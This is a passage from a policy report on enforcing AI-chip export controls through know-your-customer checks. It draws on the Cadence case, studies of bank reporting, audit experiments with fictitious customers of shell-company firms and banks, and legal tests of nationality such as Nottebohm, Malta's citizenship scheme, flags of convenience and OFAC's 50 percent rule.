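So the supplier is $8.3 million better off not asking. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on them. The supplier can lose a profitable sale by inquiring, and if it sells anyway, its record of the inquiry is evidence against it.

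US export rules partly guard against this by counting awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but a 30% chance that the buyer is a front isn't a high probability. The penalty statute requires knowledge for only some of the acts it lists, so a supplier can sometimes break the law without knowing it. That does little to help enforce § 744.24, because the license requirement there itself depends on knowledge.

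### Cadence and the customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The United States had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

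Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about the listing the same day, but the company's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the name "Central South CAD Center", or CSCC. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees installed hardware on the university's campus and hid the real customer from Cadence's compliance staff. Some of those involved earned sales commissions.

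A check of the name alone could have missed this. The US government added CSCC and other aliases to the university's listing only in 2019 and 2022, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025). But anyone who compared the delivery address with the university's would have had good reason to ask questions.

Cadence stopped selling to CSCC in 2020 because of its link to the university. It then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip company that shared personnel with CSCC, and kept supplying Phytium until February 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) reports that the sales to CSCC came to $45.3 million. After the two agencies credited each other's fines, Cadence owed more than $140 million in total, about three times those sales.

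At a 50% margin, a penalty of that size would deter such sales if the chance of paying it were above about 16%. However, Cadence agreed to pay almost ten years after the first violation, long after the salespeople had earned their commissions. The case also shows that "the seller" may be several people with different interests. The compliance staff could honestly have said that they knew of no sales to the university while colleagues in China were installing its machines.

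### Three ways to make sellers ask

A government can change the supplier's calculation by imposing strict liability, which means fining the supplier whenever the chips reach a restricted company, regardless of what the supplier knew. It can presume that the supplier knew if the customer refuses to answer, as BIS does in Note 3 of the November 2026 rule. Or it can require an inspection and fine suppliers that skip it, whether or not the customer is a front. The table continues the example and assumes that BIS audits one in ten suppliers' files for a missing inspection.

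| Rule | Expected profit without an inquiry ($ million) | Expected profit with an inquiry ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| BIS must prove knowledge | 42.8 | 34.5 |
| Strict liability | 26.0 | 34.5 |
| Presumed knowledge, customer refuses to answer | 26.0 | 34.5 |
| Presumed knowledge, customer sends a reassuring letter | 42.8 | 34.5 |
| Duty to inspect | 22.8 | 34.5 |

Strict liability makes the inquiry worthwhile, but only because the example assumes that an inquiry always finds the truth. When a supplier cannot resolve its doubts, it must either take the risk or refuse the customer. If BIS discovers 40% of sales to fronts, a distributor with a 10% margin should refuse any customer with more than a 12.5% chance of being a front. Seven out of eight customers at that threshold are honest. A chip designer with a 50% margin would keep selling until the chance reached 62.5%. Strict liability would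 therefore harm honest customers most where margins are thin, and it might not stop a very profitable seller from taking bad risks.

It is also harsh on a careful supplier who is fooled by a good forgery. Commerce can consider culpability when it sets a fine, but if it reduces fines for every supplier with a complete file, suppliers will again care more about completing the file than about checking whether it is true.

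Presuming knowledge is cheaper and does less harm to honest customers, who can usually answer, though some may refuse for good reasons, such as a promise of confidentiality to their own clients. But any answer may be enough to avoid the presumption. A front company that would have stayed silent now has a reason to send a reassuring letter, and once the supplier has one, BIS must again prove what the supplier knew.

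An inspection is harder to fake than a letter, since an inspector can count the servers and notice an empty building. But the inspector can't see who logs in from abroad, so a duty to inspect has to cover the data center's contracts and usage records too. An inspection costing $500,000 adds 0.5% to the price of a $100 million order but 50% to a $1 million order, so suppliers would probably drop their small customers. For the largest orders, a duty to inspect seems the best of the three, because there are few such buyers and the supplier can afford to inspect each one.

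### What happened when banks had to report

Banks have faced similar incentives for decades. Előd Takáts, an economist, built the first formal model of how governments enforce the rules against money laundering. In the model, which Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, sets out, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and then decide whether to report it. It pays a fine only if the government later proves laundering that it failed to report, and pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer. The bank will therefore report even a transfer that looks harmless if:

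chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of a report

Suppose one in 100 of a bank's transfers is laundering, and monitoring gives the right signal 90% of the time. A transfer that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks harmless has a 0.11% chance. Monitoring a transfer costs the bank $50 and reporting one costs $100, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering. With these numbers, a fine between about $135,000 and $1.8 million makes the bank monitor its customers and report only the suspicious transfers. If the fine is smaller, the bank saves money by not monitoring. A larger fine leads it to report everything, and the government then learns no more than it would by picking transfers at random.

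Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In his model, as fines rise, the government prosecutes more launderers at first, but eventually only as many as it would without any reports. He proposes lowering fines, or charging banks a fee for each report to give them a reason to be selective.

American figures fit the model. Fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports every year, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. These figures are only national totals for a few years, though, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Takáts describes the evidence as scattered.

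The evidence from Italian banks is mixed. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when supervisors had followed the inspection with a reprimand, a fine or some other action. The increase included high-quality reports. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied Italian reports from 2009 to 2012, after a reform meant to make banks more selective, and concluded that banks were probably still reporting too many innocent customers.

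The comparison of inspected and uninspected banks is stronger evidence than the study by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, who had to infer from a theoretical model how many launderers the banks missed. But the comparison tests inspections rather than very large fines, so Takáts could still be right about the fines. Gara and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where sanctions were harsher.

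None of these studies measures whether crime fell. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues come closest, finding that Italian banks put deterrence ahead of accuracy, but their model assumes the deterrent effect. There is therefore better evidence that bank checks produce useful reports than that they reduce laundering.

Seizure figures may understate what the checks achieve. A criminal who never opens an account because the bank would ask questions leaves no money to seize. A customer file may also help investigators years later in a case that nobody counts as a success of the checks, and Cadence's internal emails became evidence in a similar way. But seizures would also be low if the checks did nothing. The price of laundering is a better indicator. Takáts cites estimates of 5% to 15% of the money laundered, which suggests that the system as a whole makes laundering expensive but doesn't stop it.

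Chip suppliers differ from the banks Takáts describes, which he treats as honest informants. A supplier that can make $50 million on one doubtful order has a much stronger reason to keep quiet than a bank that earns a few dollars on a transfer, so cutting the fines for suppliers would be risky. BIS is also less likely to receive more reports than it can handle, because there are few large buyers.

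Employees often know things that the compliance department doesn't. *Money laundering and whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) proposes using money from fines to reward people who expose serious failures at banks. A US bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would do much the same for export violations, according to *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement* (Edwards, 2025). Rewards would make BIS more likely to discover a prohibited sale and to prove that the seller knew about the violation. Several people at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary could have claimed such a reward.

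### Nvidia's list and the 51 percent demand

Nvidia reportedly does more than collect letters. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had introduced a "white list" and more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips. Its staff visit data centers, verify contracts and interview end users, according to Nair's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. Many of the companies that failed the checks were small cloud providers, and they can reapply after making changes. Reuters could not verify the report.

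These checks are closer to a duty to inspect than to paperwork, and Nvidia seems to have adopted them under pressure from the US government. They may cost Nvidia little, because if it can sell every chip it makes, refusing a doubtful customer loses it only the difference between that customer's price and the next one's. The refused cloud providers lose much more, and some may have failed the checks because their records were poor.

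In November the Financial Times reported another Nvidia demand, that cloud companies sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Sales staff had reportedly passed it on by word of mouth since the summer, and it applied worldwide but only to future contracts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the demand, but replied that US policy encourages cloud companies to "win business everywhere they can".

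If the report is accurate, Nvidia counts all Chinese customers together. Unlike BIS's test for a single main user, this would stop two unrelated Chinese developers from sharing most of a small data center. But Nvidia's demand limits only the share of chips rented to Chinese customers, so the amount of compute they can rent grows with the provider's size. A provider with 1,000 chips could rent them 490, and one with 100,000 could rent them 49,000, enough for the very large training run that Heim and Egan had in mind. The November rule now sets a much lower limit for large data centers without a license. Nvidia's limit is stricter only for a provider with fewer than about 1,545 H200s, assuming the provider has one data center and BIS counts its restricted customers together.

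The ratio also doesn't limit which Chinese companies rent the chips or what they do with them. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue. If so, a provider could rent all its newest chips to Chinese developers for $49 million and earn $51 million from other customers for storage and older machines. A developer that moves its head office out of China, as Ellery Compute's customer did, might not count as Chinese. Because Nvidia made the demand verbally, outsiders would find it hard to establish what it asked for or what the provider promised.

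Honest providers also stand to lose money. One in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough customers outside America, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". By 26 November, a week after the new rule took effect, Nvidia had stopped all chip shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). It may just be waiting for the licenses that the rule requires. In the meantime, even customers who passed its inspections may have to wait.

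## Experiments in which fictitious customers tested identity checks

Given their incentives, some sellers will probably skip KYC checks, and researchers can measure how many do by posing as customers. The largest such tests involved banks and firms that set up companies for other people, and US government auditors have run smaller ones on sellers of military equipment. None of these tests included a cloud provider or a chip seller, so their results apply to compute only by analogy.

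### Asking 3,773 firms for a shell company

A shell company has no business of its own but can still own property and hold a bank account. Anyone can buy one online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, usually from a firm that handles the paperwork. Under FATF's international standard, the authorities must be able to find out who really owns such a company. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman argue in *Global Shell Games* that the authorities can do this in practice only if the firm that sets up the company identifies its customer. In 2010 and 2011 they tested whether firms did.

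The researchers searched Google for firms that set up companies in every country and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of them, in 182 countries. Almost half the firms were American, so the researchers ran a separate experiment on most of the American ones. The emails came from 21 invented consultants. Each said he wanted to set up a company to reduce his taxes, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would have to send.

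In the baseline email, the consultant lived in one of eight small, rich countries, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treat as a sign of possible terrorist financing. Other versions kept the baseline customer but mentioned FATF's identification rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered extra payment for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from differences between the emails.

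Two people independently scored every reply, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A firm complied fully only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document. It complied partly if it asked for something less, such as an ordinary scan of a passport. A firm that offered a company without asking for any identification did not comply.

Among the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification, and another 26% asked for some but not enough. About half of the rest asked for certified documents, and the others refused the business.

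About 60% of the emails got no reply. If firms stayed silent to avoid a suspicious customer, the checks would work better than they appear to from the replies. To test this, the researchers sent the silent firms a note asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the customer's profile seems to have mattered in the international sample, where 45% of firms ignored the baseline customer and 58% ignored the suspected terrorist financier.

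### Mentioning the law, looking risky and offering more money

The table gives the results outside the separate American experiment, as percentages of all emails sent.

| Email | No ID requested | Some ID requested | Certified ID requested | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| FATF rule mentioned | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Penalties mentioned | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
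| Extra payment offered | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |

Telling firms about the rule made almost no difference, so ignorance of it probably isn't the main problem. Mentioning FATF's penalties did not significantly reduce offers to do business without identification either. In the American experiment, such offers fell from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails when the email instead mentioned enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. This was apparently because the agency could act against American firms directly.

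The consultant who looked corrupt was as likely as the baseline customer to get an offer without identification. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's own figures hardly support their further conclusion that firms which answered him were less likely to demand certified documents. Among firms that replied, 34% asked the baseline customer for certified documents and 33% asked the corrupt-looking one. The share in the table is lower for him mainly because fewer firms answered him, put off by the risk.

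Firms were more careful with the suspected terrorist financier. He would have had to write to 18.5 firms, on average, to find one that would sell him a company without requiring identification, compared with 11.5 for the baseline customer.

The evidence on bribery is weaker than the report's summary suggests. The summary says demands for certified documents "fell precipitously" when the customer offered extra money, but the drop was from 18.9% to 14.2% of emails, which is statistically significant. Offers of service that required no identification also fell, though possibly by chance. They should have become more common if the money had bought anonymity. Some firms may have settled for an uncertified copy while others became suspicious and didn't reply. The emails also didn't specify how much extra the customer would pay. One American firm insulted the suspected terrorist financier and then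 told him that such a service would cost at least $5,000 a month.

### Tax havens did better than rich countries

A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find one that would sell a company without asking for identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries. American firms seldom answered, but 41.5% of those that did asked for no identification. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American experiment asked for notarized documents. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered to sell a company without identification.

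Rich countries also did worse in *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which covered 1,639 firms in 176 countries. But Findley, Nielson and Sharman co-wrote it and its design was similar, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

Several countries that regulated these firms had near-perfect records, while the United States did not regulate them. An American firm that asked for no identification was therefore ignoring an international standard, but not necessarily breaking the law. Stricter laws seem to help somewhat. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the strictness of each country's laws in 2010 with its firms' performance in the experiment. Strictness accounted for about 17% of the variation between countries (r² = 0.17), and the United States did far worse than its laws would predict.

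The same paper reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after governments had spent a decade tightening the rules on company ownership. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers had compiled a new, larger list of firms, and some of the original firms had closed, so the checks may not have actually become weaker. But the figures are no evidence that the new rules improved the checks.

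### Banks ask for a passport, but not always the owner's

Banks are probably a better comparison for chip suppliers, because the law requires them to check customers and governments have fined some of them billions of dollars. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote to about 5,000 banks asking to open accounts for companies. This time the companies were real, incorporated by the researchers and owned by one of them, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime.

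The researchers again varied the risk at random. Some companies came from Australia or New Zealand, and others from tax havens, from countries with a reputation for corruption, or from Pakistan, which the researchers chose to signal terrorist financing. Some emails also insisted that the owner's name remain secret. The stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million over five years.

Banks answered 22.7% of the 15,563 emails. They reacted clearly only to the demand for secrecy and the link to Pakistan, mostly by turning more customers away rather than checking them more carefully. Turnover made no significant difference. In their summary of the published version, *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe the banks as barely distinguishing between high-risk and low-risk customers. The 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked to predict the results expected much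 larger effects.

The result fits poorly with the idea in the previous section that banks weigh fines against profits. A bank doing so should have treated a company with $30 million differently from one with $500,000. Findley and his co-authors think that bank employees instead follow a fixed routine for every new account. If they are right, a larger fine helps only if it leads the bank to change that routine.

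Identity checks can also fail to identify a company's owner. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. The research assistants who wrote the emails did not own the companies, yet they could apparently have sent their own passports. A criminal could similarly send a hired director's passport, and the bank would then have a genuine passport on file without knowing who controlled the account.

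### Undercover purchases of controlled goods

Findley, Nielson and Sharman only made inquiries in their shell-company experiment, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has completed purchases. In 2008 and 2009, its investigators posed as a fictitious company and tried to buy military and dual-use goods subject to export controls. They obtained 12 different items, according to a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing (2009). GAO concluded that buyers inside the United States could get such technology "easily and legally".

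No law required the sellers to investigate domestic buyers. OODA Loop reports that the sellers only asked the investigators to sign forms promising not to misuse the goods. A buyer who planned to misuse them could have signed the same forms.

The investigators then sent dummy versions of some items abroad, and no one stopped the shipments. Several agencies told GAO they had no practical way to find such goods among all the people and packages leaving the country, according to Citizens Trade Campaign's *GAO Finds Sensitive U.S. Technology Can Be Exported Easily and Legally* (2011). GAO's Gregory Kutz therefore told Congress that the key was to stop such buyers at the source, as SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Says U.S. Export Control System Needs "Fundamental Reexamination"* reports.

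The failure here was due more to the law than to the sellers. The November 2026 rule leaves a similar gap for chips rented inside the United States.

In a later test, GAO invented a law enforcement agency and persuaded the Pentagon's Defense Logistics Agency to transfer about 100 controlled surplus items worth $1.2 million to it, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017). The logistics agency was supposed to check, and an official could have discovered that the invented agency's website cited a nonexistent law by looking it up. The logistics agency isn't a business that depends on sales, so a seller can evidently be careless without a strong profit motive.

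GAO used one invented organization in each of these tests. Its results show that such a buyer can succeed, but not how often.

### From shell companies to chips

The email experiments mostly measured whether sellers ask for identification. The researchers gave their invented consultants false names but never sent a forged passport, so we don't know how many of the careful firms would have noticed a forgery. This matters for compute because the buyers most worth stopping will usually have documents ready. For example, Ellery Compute's customer, the invented developer that moved its registered head office out of China, would have passed the check by sending certified copies of everything.

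A firm that spends five minutes answering an email may ask for more before it takes the customer's money, though some firms don't. Sharman recounts in Good Authority that in 2012 a journalist from the American broadcaster NPR actually bought shell companies from two firms, one in Belize and one in Delaware, and only the Belize firm checked the customer's identity. But a large chip order involves months of negotiation, a contract, delivery to a particular building and installation, and the supplier can notice something wrong at each step. This is probably the best reason to expect chip suppliers to do better than the firms in the experiments.

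A supplier with a $100 million order can also afford an inspection, whereas a firm that earns a few hundred dollars from selling a shell company can't afford to spend a day investigating the buyer. The banks' indifference to turnover is only weak evidence that sellers take no more care with larger customers, because $30 million over five years is not much money to a large bank, and the employee who answers a stranger's email probably wouldn't handle a $100 million order.

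Suppliers are also more tempted to approve large orders. Responses to the offer of extra payment in the shell-company experiment are weak evidence of how a supplier would behave with $50 million of profit at stake. The buyer also has more to gain from a large order, and can afford a real office, local staff and good lawyers. A false customer is therefore more likely to pass the checks, especially if the supplier would rather not find out.

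Chip suppliers also have a legal duty that American company-formation firms and GAO's sellers did not, and the response to the Internal Revenue Service suggests that sellers notice an enforcer that can reach them. But the banks had legal duties too, and they often asked for the required documents without finding out whether the documents belonged to the right person. A data center that must report on its KYC checks to a chip supplier may well do the same.

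Perhaps the most important difference is how many sellers a buyer can try. In the first shell-company experiment, 8.7% of emails led to an offer without identification. If each seller decides independently, a buyer who approaches ten of them has this chance of at least one such offer:

1 − 0.913¹⁰ = 60%

Even if every seller is careful 91% of the time, a buyer who tries 50 sellers has a 99% chance of succeeding with at least one, provided that a refusal by one seller doesn't warn the others.

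A developer that wants to rent 700 of the newest chips can shop around like this among many small cloud providers, but few companies could supply 50,000 in one place. The small providers are more like the firms in the shell-company experiment than Nvidia is, because their orders are smaller and they have less money to spend on each check. KYC checks will therefore probably work best on the largest orders and worst on smaller rentals through resellers.

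GAO could test this fairly cheaply. It could incorporate a few real companies with hidden owners, ask a random sample of cloud providers to rent them 800 chips, and count how many providers found out who the owners were.

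## How residency, nationality and ownership tests have been met on paper

Even the most careful seller in those experiments might have approved the fictional developer in Shenzhen, which moved its registered head office abroad to pass a headquarters test. Courts, tax authorities and sanctions officials have dealt with such moves for decades. People have bought citizenships, shipowners have registered ships in countries the ships never visit, and companies have rented offices where nobody works.

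### Nottebohm and the "genuine connection"

Friedrich Nottebohm, a German, moved to Guatemala in 1905 and went into trade, banking and plantations there with his brothers. In October 1939, a month after the Second World War began, he applied for citizenship of neutral Liechtenstein, which waived its usual requirement of three years' residence. Nottebohm paid 25,000 Swiss francs to a village and 12,500 to the state, became a citizen within weeks and went back to Guatemala. In 1943 Guatemala arrested him as an enemy alien and handed him over to the United States, which interned him until 1946. Guatemala later confiscated his property.

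Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on Nottebohm's behalf at the International Court of Justice. A state can normally bring such a claim only for its own nationals, so the judges had to decide whether Guatemala was obliged to accept his new Liechtenstein citizenship. The court held in *Nottebohm Case (Second Phase)* (1955), by eleven votes to three, that Guatemala was not, and dismissed the claim without ruling on how Guatemala had treated him.

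The majority reasoned that nationality reflects a "genuine connection" between a person and a state. They looked at where Nottebohm lived, where he did business, where his family was and why he had applied for Liechtenstein nationality. He had been settled in Guatemala for 34 years, as Melbourne Law School's *Nottebohm Case (Lichtenstein v. Guatemala)* notes, and relatives had said he wanted to spend his old age there. The judges called his ties to Liechtenstein "extremely tenuous" in comparison (quoted in SCC Online's *Nottebohm Case Interpretation of Nationality under International Law*). They concluded that he had wanted a neutral country's protection and did not intend to live there.

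After the judgment, Liechtenstein could still treat him as a citizen, but Guatemala could ignore his new passport. Similarly, an export control agency can accept that a developer is lawfully registered in Singapore and still class it as Chinese.

The decision has had many critics. Before 1955, courts had compared a person's ties to two countries mainly when the person was a citizen of both. Nottebohm had given up his German citizenship and had never become Guatemalan, so after the judgment no state could bring a claim for him. In *Dissenting Opinion of M. Guggenheim, Judge « ad hoc »*, Guggenheim agreed that the court could look behind a naturalization certificate, but only to check whether the naturalization was genuine under Liechtenstein's own law.

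Spiro (2019), in *Nottebohm and 'Genuine Link'*, argues that the genuine-link requirement was never a general rule of international law and that later courts have seldom relied on it. An industry body for firms that sell citizenship and residence published the paper, which is a reason for some caution. But the UN's International Law Commission also declined to require a genuine link in its 2006 draft rules on diplomatic protection, because it worried that a strict test would leave millions of people who live outside their country of citizenship with no state to protect them.

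Nottebohm could not easily have passed the court's test on paper, because the court looked at most of his life. His case was also easy to decide, because almost every fact connected him to Guatemala. A developer with founders in Shenzhen, a head office in Singapore, investors in California and engineers in all three places would be much harder to classify.

### Malta's empty flats

Malta began selling citizenship in 2014. An applicant contributed €650,000 to the state, invested another €150,000, and either bought a home for at least €350,000 or rented one for at least €16,000 a year. After the European Commission objected that this was a plain sale, Malta required applicants to be resident for a year before they got the passport.

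In 2021 the Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation and several newspapers, including the Guardian, reported on leaked files from Henley & Partners, the firm that had designed Malta's citizenship-by-investment scheme. Applicants rented flats that often stood empty, and some planned to spend less than three weeks in Malta during their year of residence. Advisers suggested donating to local charities and joining clubs as evidence of ties to Malta.

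Most of this was apparently lawful. Malta required legal residence, which an applicant could have without being there. The minimum rent over five years was €80,000, about an eighth of the main contribution, so the residence condition added little to the price. The charity donations point to a weakness in tests like the one in *Nottebohm*, under which a court can weigh many kinds of connection. Once applicants know which connections count, advisers can sell them as a package.

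On 29 April 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a later version of Malta's investor citizenship scheme broke EU law. The Commission had argued that EU countries may naturalize only people with a genuine link to the country. An advocate general, who advises the judges, had recommended dismissing the case because he found no such requirement in EU law. The judges did not adopt the Commission's test, but they held that a member state may not in effect sell its nationality, and EU citizenship with it, for payments or investments fixed in advance. They reasoned that nationality rests on solidarity and good faith between a state and its citizens.

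On residence, the judges noted that applicants had to be in Malta only to give biometric data and take the oath of allegiance, and treated this as a sign that the scheme was a commercial transaction. But they did not say how many days of presence would have been enough, or that every new citizen must have a genuine link to the country.

Spiro wrote six years before this judgment, and the judgment supports only part of his argument. The court still hasn't made the genuine link a general rule, but states are no longer free to grant nationality on whatever terms they like. The court condemned the sale of nationality itself, so it didn't have to measure each applicant's ties. Export authorities could try something similar with firms that sell ready-made foreign parent companies to Chinese developers. These firms would probably be easier to identify than each developer's connections.

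### Using a bought residence to mislead a bank

A false claim of residence can also defeat tax reporting by banks. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which more than 100 countries apply, a bank reports a foreign customer's account to the country where the customer is resident for tax. A German tax evader can buy citizenship of a Caribbean country and give a bank in a tax haven an address in that country. The bank then reports the account to the Caribbean country, which may not tax the income, instead of to Germany.

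The economists Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska tested whether tax evaders buy citizenship to give their banks a new country of residence. Using statistics on cross-border bank deposits, they compared how much money customers from a given country held in tax havens before and after that country began selling citizenship. Deposits rose after the sales began, which is consistent with this kind of evasion.

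Langenmayr and Zyska describe this as indirect evidence. The statistics are totals for each country and don't identify account holders, so some of the increase may have had other causes. They also don't show how many buyers wanted the passport for another reason, such as easier travel. Still, the study is useful because Langenmayr and Zyska looked for the effect of relabelling in movements of money, whereas the Maltese files show only how a few hundred applicants met one condition.

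The OECD, the organization of rich countries that wrote the reporting standard, responded in 2018 by advising banks to also ask customers who might have bought their residence whether they have the right to live elsewhere, whether they spent more than 90 days in another country during the previous year, and where they filed their tax returns. The customer can lie about all three, but the answers have to be consistent, and filing a false tax return is itself a crime.

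### Ships that rarely see their home port

A merchant ship has the nationality of the country that registers it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between the ship and that country, but doesn't define the term. According to the UN's trade body, UNCTAD, more than 70% of the world's shipping capacity has for years been registered outside the owner's country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's capacity.

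Most of these owners choose a foreign flag for lower taxes and fewer restrictions on whom they can hire, not to hide anything, and the registries advertise for their business. The figures are therefore evidence that a registration reveals little about who controls a ship, even when everybody follows the rules.

Guinea challenged one such registration after arresting an oil tanker, the *Saiga*, in October 1997 for selling fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state. A Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish firm managed it, a Geneva firm had chartered it, and its officers and crew were Ukrainian. Its provisional registration had expired six weeks before the arrest. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that the ship had no genuine link to Saint Vincent.

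The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999 in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*. It held that the genuine link requirement exists to make countries carry out their duties towards the ships they register, such as checking that the ships are safe, and that other countries cannot challenge a registration because the link is missing. The tribunal also found that Guinea had not proved that there was no link.

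Almost the same phrase led to opposite results in two courts. In *Nottebohm*, the judges examined the ties and found them too weak. In *Saiga*, the country that doubted the ties had to prove that they didn't exist, which is difficult when the other side holds the documents abroad.

Governments tried to define the phrase in a 1986 UN convention, which would have required each country to make sure that its own citizens had a real part in owning or crewing the ships it registered. Too few countries ratified the convention for it to come into force. Countries that earned money from registering foreign ships had little reason to want it.

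Ports have had more success by inspecting ships. Since the 1980s, groups of countries have agreed to check the ships that call at their ports, whatever flag they fly, and to detain unsafe ones. An inspector can detain a ship with a cracked hull without knowing who owns it. This works for safety because the danger is in the ship itself, but it doesn't help a government that wants to stop a particular owner from trading.

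### Letterbox companies and economic substance

Companies can get a new nationality more cheaply than people can. A letterbox company has a registered address but no real business there, and one of its most common uses is treaty shopping. For example, a country might tax dividends paid to American investors at 15% but have a treaty with the Netherlands that lowers the rate to 5%. An American investor who expects $10 million a year in dividends could set up a Dutch letterbox company to receive them and save $1 million a year, many times what the company would cost.

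The EU Court of Justice considered such companies in a 2006 case about Cadbury Schweppes, the British confectionery company. It had subsidiaries in Dublin that paid 10% tax, and Britain wanted to tax their profits. The court ruled that Britain could do so only if the subsidiaries were "wholly artificial arrangements". Wanting to pay less tax did not make them artificial. The tax authority had to look at facts that outsiders could check, especially whether the subsidiary had premises, staff and equipment.

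From 2019, under pressure from the EU, Jersey, the Cayman Islands, Bermuda and several other low-tax places wrote similar requirements into law. A company in certain kinds of business must be managed locally, do its main income-earning work there, and have adequate staff, spending and premises. Its directors must hold enough meetings on the island.

These rules made letterbox companies more expensive but left room for nominal compliance. A company may hire a local firm to do much of the work, and one such firm can serve many clients. Companies that only hold shares face a lighter test, even though a holding company is what someone needs to change a group's nationality. Directors can also fly in, approve decisions that others have already made elsewhere, and fly home. Inspectors can use the word "adequate" in the rules to object to this, but only if they examine the company's arrangements.

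Tax treaties now often include a purpose test as well. Under the version the OECD recommended in 2015, a country can refuse the lower tax rate if it is reasonable to conclude that getting it was one of the main purposes of the arrangement. The taxpayer can still keep the lower rate by showing that granting it fits the purpose of the treaty. A rented office and two employees may not be enough to pass this test, because the tax authority can ask why the company put them in that country.

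In 2021 the European Commission proposed a law against shell companies. A company with mostly passive, cross-border income and outsourced management would have had to report whether it had premises, an active bank account, and local directors or staff. If it lacked any of these, tax authorities would have presumed it was a shell unless it proved otherwise. EU governments dropped the proposal in June 2025, after many companies complained that it duplicated existing rules.

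The hypothetical developer from Shenzhen would probably fail the Cadbury Schweppes test, since its new head office has an address but its engineers and managers are still in China. If it rented a floor, hired thirty people and flew its directors in four times a year, the answer would be less obvious. It would then fail only a test that also covered who decides what it trains, or why it moved.

### From 50 percent to 49

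US sanctions law has long used a simpler test. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze, or "block". Under its 50 percent rule, an unlisted company is also blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it in total, directly or through other companies.

OFAC tests each company in an ownership chain separately instead of multiplying the percentages along the chain. Suppose a blocked person owns part of company A, A owns part of B, and B owns part of C, which runs a data center. If blocked owners hold at least 50% of A, then A counts as fully blocked, and so does its whole stake in B. OFAC then applies the same test to B and C.

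| Person's share of A | A's share of B | B's share of C | Blocked persons' economic share of C | Is C blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | Yes |
| 49% | 50% | 50% | 12.25% | No |
| 100% | 100% | 49% | 49% | No |
| 100% | 100% | 49%, and another blocked person owns 1% | 50% | Yes |

In the second row, the person has sold 1% of A. This reduces his economic share of the data center by a quarter of a percentage point, but all three companies are now free to do business with Americans. His share of C is almost four times as large in the third row as in the first, yet C is blocked only in the first row.

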